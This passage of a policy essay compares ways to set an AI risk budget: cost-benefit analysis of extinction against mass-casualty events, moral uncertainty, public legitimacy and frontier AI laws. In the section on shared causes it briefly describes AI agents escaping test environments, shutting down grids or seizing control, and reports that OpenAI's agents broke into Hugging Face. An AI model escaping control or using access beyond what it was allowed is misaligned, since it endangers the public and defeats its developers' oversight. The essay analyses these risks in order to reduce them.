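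2. They list measures that would reduce the risk. These include prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, a system that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. They value the lives saved. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.
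4. They discount the benefits, because US agencies give less weight to benefits that arrive later.

The calculation is

$$\text{benefit} = \frac{\Delta p \times \tfrac{5}{9} \times N \times V}{(1+r)^{10}}$$

Δ*p* is the reduction in risk, *N* is the US population of 330 million, *V* is the value of a statistical life and *r* is the yearly discount rate. Cutting the risk by 0.1 points saves about 180,000 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth about $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% for ten years.

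| Assumptions | Benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Cut of 0.1 points, $7 million a life, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| The same, counting only Americans alive today | $517 billion | $1.30 |
| Cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million a life, 3% discount rate | $8.05 trillion | $20 |

Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic than 0.1. They also leave out everyone outside the United States, so the benefits to the world would be much larger.

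The weakest step is the estimate of how much the spending would cut the risk, which is a judgement. They defend it by imagining a very large number of worlds like ours and claiming the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their harshest assumptions, the spending breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or about a thirtieth of the risk they estimate for the decade. That is a small reduction for $400 billion, but nobody can measure whether the money achieved it.

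The risk estimates also don't quite match the calculation. The formula assumes at least 5 billion deaths, but Ord's 10% for AI covers existential catastrophes, which could include a permanent dictatorship that kills few people. On the other hand, as Shulman and Thornley point out, Ord's 3% for engineered pandemics leaves out those that would kill billions but allow recovery. They also accept that the risk may be lower this decade than in later ones. These problems don't defeat the argument, because even if the risk per decade were only 0.5%, the measures would break even by cutting it by about an eighth.

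Their main calculation doesn't cover the 80-million-death pandemic, because it counts only catastrophes that kill more than half of all people. But the method is easy to extend to smaller events because it values an event by the number of deaths. An event that kills 1% of Americans is therefore 1% as bad as one that kills them all, which again gives a weight of 0.01.

Under this method, Plan A has 0.5 percentage points more weighted risk than Plan B, or 1.65 million more expected American deaths. At $7 million each, those deaths cost about $11.6 trillion before discounting. A government that relied on cost-benefit analysis would choose Plan A only if wider access to AI brought Americans at least that much in other benefits.

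Shulman and Thornley calculate how much a government should pay to reduce risk, but a risk budget is the amount of risk it should accept in return for AI's benefits. Setting one by cost-benefit analysis would also require estimating those benefits, which is at least as hard as estimating the risks.

### Moral uncertainty

A government may not know whether future people matter as much as living ones. Suppose it gives 50% credence to a view on which only the deaths of living people count, so a collapse has a weight of 0.9 and the smaller event 0.01. It gives the other 50% to a view on which the whole future counts and survivors recover fully, so both weights are close to zero. The average weights are 0.45 and 0.005. Plan A then has a weighted risk of 1.0% and Plan B 0.95%, so Plan B is slightly better. In this example, Plan B is better whenever the credence in the first view is above 44%.

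The averaging assumes that extinction is equally bad on both views. A defender of existential-only accounting can object that extinction loses 8 billion lives on one view and 10^16 on the other, so the second view should count for far more. If the government measures everything in lives, even a one-in-a-million credence in the second view adds 10 billion expected lives to the loss from extinction, which is more than the number of people now alive. The second view would then dominate the decision, although the government almost entirely rejects it.

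MacAskill and Assadi object that similar reasoning always favours whichever theory claims the highest stakes, and their objection is reasonable here too. But it gives no positive reason to treat extinction as equally bad on every view, and doing so is only a convenient compromise. Separate caps are less sensitive to this problem. People who care about living people can ask for a strict cap on mass-casualty events, and those who care about the far future can ask for one on existential events, without either group having to accept the other's scale.

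### Public legitimacy

Under existential-only accounting, an official who chose Plan A would have to tell voters that a one-in-ten chance of 80 million deaths had not affected the decision. Most voters would probably object, since most members of the public disagreed with Parfit when Schubert and colleagues asked them his question plainly.

Shulman and Thornley argue that a government that treated the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss would have reason to demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for even tiny reductions in existential risk. It might pay researchers to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or train people in underground colonies to rebuild civilisation. It would have to fund this by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care and the arts. They conclude that no democratic government could adopt such a policy and keep it, whereas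 cost-benefit analysis rests largely on what citizens are willing to pay.

Following public opinion could also lead to a worse budget. Most people surveyed by Coleman and colleagues would give extinction the highest priority only if it were very likely, and a budget based on this attitude might tolerate far too much existential risk.

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists, people who care about the far future, should rely on persuasion. Governments can include in their calculations what citizens will pay for moral reasons as well as for their own safety. If Americans would pay $5 a year each to protect humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where some people could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. They say longtermists should not push governments, even in private, to go beyond what citizens will support. One reason is respect for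 other people's preferences. Another is that the public might shut longtermists out altogether if it feared they would go too far.

Legitimacy matters even more when a company sets the budget, because voters can't remove a company's board the way they can remove a government that accepts a 10% chance of a terrible pandemic on their behalf. This is a good reason for companies to publish what they count and how much weight they give it, but it doesn't prove that any particular weight is correct.

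### Shared causes

Some failures could lead to either a mass-casualty event or an existential catastrophe. If a company monitors its AI agents badly, an agent that escapes its test environment might shut down a power grid, or it might gain resources and eventually take control of much more. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published after its agents broke into Hugging Face, that it blocks internet access during training and now monitors all internal uses that involve tools. These precautions should reduce both risks.

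Shulman and Thornley think that, at present levels of spending, many of the best ways to save lives soon are also among the best ways to reduce existential risk. Their main examples are AI safety research and pandemic monitoring. They also think that further spending brings steeply diminishing returns, because the measures overlap.

In their illustration, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total existential risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and a monitoring system would halve the second. Either one alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but once one is in place, adding the other would reduce it by only a quarter of a point. They conclude that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost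 as much as one devoted to the far future. Their graph of the overlap is not to scale, and they don't estimate the size of the remaining difference.

They also acknowledge that nuclear war is an exception. On Ord's figures, the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century is 5%, but the chance that nuclear war directly causes an existential catastrophe is only 0.1%. Cost-benefit analysis would therefore justify spending more on preventing nuclear war than existential-only accounting would, unless war greatly increases later existential risk.

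AI catastrophes can also have different causes. A filter that stops a chatbot from helping people make pathogens may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover, and Plans A and B differ because one is better against terrorists and the other against loss of control. If every cause were shared, the plan with the lower chance of a pandemic would also have the lower chance of extinction, and both kinds of accounting would usually choose it. Shared causes therefore reduce the downside of counting mass-casualty events, but the decision to count them matters only where the causes differ.

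### Easier measurement

Governments can learn about lesser disasters from experience. In a footnote, Shulman and Thornley make an argument about pandemics that doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. They say pandemics about as damaging as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, for a risk of 1% a year. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. If so, cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley think their pandemic measures would cost less than that and reduce the risk by more.

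Experience is much less useful for checking estimates of existential risk than estimates of mass-casualty risk. Suppose one adviser puts existential risk at 0.5% over ten years and another at 0.9%, and the ten years pass safely. The first adviser had given that result a 99.5% chance and the second 99.1%, so the safe decade barely helps us decide who was right. A 10% chance of a mass-casualty event is easier to check, at least with several decades or many similar forecasts to compare.

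For AI, however, the advantage is smaller than it looks. No AI-designed pathogen has caused a pandemic, and the frequency of natural pandemics is a poor guide to how often terrorists will succeed with AI's help. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave only a very wide range for the chance of an AI disaster that large. Only small AI accidents are common enough to give a reliable rate, so anyone setting a budget has to extrapolate from them to far worse events.

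### Whether frequent harms crowd out the worst one

A budget that rewards what people can measure could increase existential risk. Suppose a company under Plan A has to keep its severity-weighted total constant, and an event that kills 1% of people has a weight of 0.04. The company screens its users better and cuts the chance of that event from 10% to 5%. This lowers the total by 0.2 percentage points, so the company could let existential risk rise from 0.5% to 0.7%.

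If all the estimates are right, the trade leaves the world no worse off by the government's chosen weights. But while the company can test whether its screening works, nobody can test whether existential risk rose by 0.2 points or by 0.6. A single total therefore encourages companies to use risk reductions that are easy to demonstrate to offset increases that are hard to detect.

Lesser harms could also draw attention away from existential risks, as terrorism drew American emergency planners' attention away from natural disasters before Hurricane Katrina. An AI regulator that spent its time on hospital outages and fraud might have nobody left to study loss of control.

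Small disasters crowd out work on existential risk when an office counts incidents without weighting them, or when its staff set priorities by the news. Weighting them keeps their share of the budget tiny. If only deaths count, a disaster that kills 50 people has about six billionths the weight of human extinction, so even if it were certain, it would add less than a millionth of a percentage point to the total. More staff and a separate team for existential risk would help prevent crowding out, whether or not the budget includes pandemics.

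A separate cap on existential risk would stop the company's trade, because nothing the company did about pandemics would allow it more existential risk. But the cap would sometimes forbid a good trade. With an existential cap of 0.8%, the government couldn't choose Plan B, even if it cared mostly about deaths and expected Plan B to save 40 million lives. Anyone who distrusts estimates of existential risk should probably accept that drawback. The crowding-out objection is a strong reason not to put everything into one total, but a much weaker reason to leave mass-casualty events out of the budget.

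### Whether ordinary law already covers them

A supporter of existential-only accounting might say that many other institutions already deal with mass-casualty events. Murder and terrorism are crimes, companies can be sued for selling dangerous products, and health agencies fight epidemics. After a pandemic, courts and voters can punish those responsible and legislators can change the rules. Nobody could do this after extinction, so existential risk needs a strict limit set in advance.

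Punishment after the event works badly for disasters this large, though. At the lowest value that Shulman and Thornley use for a statistical life, 80 million deaths would cost $560 trillion, several times the world's annual output. A company can't pay more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent such a disaster, and a terrorist who expects to die has even less. Punishment by voters wouldn't undo the deaths either.

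AI laws and company policies define catastrophe far below the existential level. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act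 for Frontier AI Models* reports that the final version, in force from 1 January 2027, uses California's thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with such laws, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses. OpenAI manages the gravest dangers under a separate Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently. The company was rewriting that framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, covered hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or severe harm to many people, in a definition that "includes, but is not limited to, existential risk". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also covers "catastrophic risks", and its May update revised a threshold for novel chemical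 and biological weapons, which could kill a great many people without ending civilisation.

These laws don't serve as a risk budget because they don't limit how likely a disaster may be. They mainly require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, and each developer chooses its own thresholds. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* caps fines for breaking these rules at $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, which could leave out a nuclear war that began with a military AI system. But developers in both states will have to assess mass-casualty risks anyway, so adding those estimates to a budget would take little extra work.

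### Whether caution delays more important work

Safety researchers, computing power and political goodwill are all limited. A company that spends six months making its models refuse dangerous questions about biology might have used that time to work on keeping control of its next model. It might also hold back a model that could help with safety research or vaccines, and a less careful rival might take the lead. On this argument, counting mass-casualty events could increase existential risk even if the arithmetic is right, because the people doing it leave out the harm caused by delay.

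The severity-weighted sum can include that tradeoff. Suppose a delay would halve the chance of the smaller event under Plan A, from 10% to 5%. At a weight of 0.01, this lowers the sum by 0.05 percentage points, so the government should reject the delay if it would raise existential risk by more than that. At a weight of 0.04, the government could accept a rise of up to 0.2 points.

Estimating the effect of a delay is harder, because a delay can also lower existential risk. Time spent on safeguards against one danger may give researchers more time to work on others. OpenAI says in its November account that its new safety requirements slow its releases but give it more confidence in them. The answer also depends on whether resources are fixed. Shulman and Thornley estimated that the world was spending less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. At that level, a government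 could pay for more work on both pandemics and loss of control, and the two would compete mainly for the few people who already know how to do the work.
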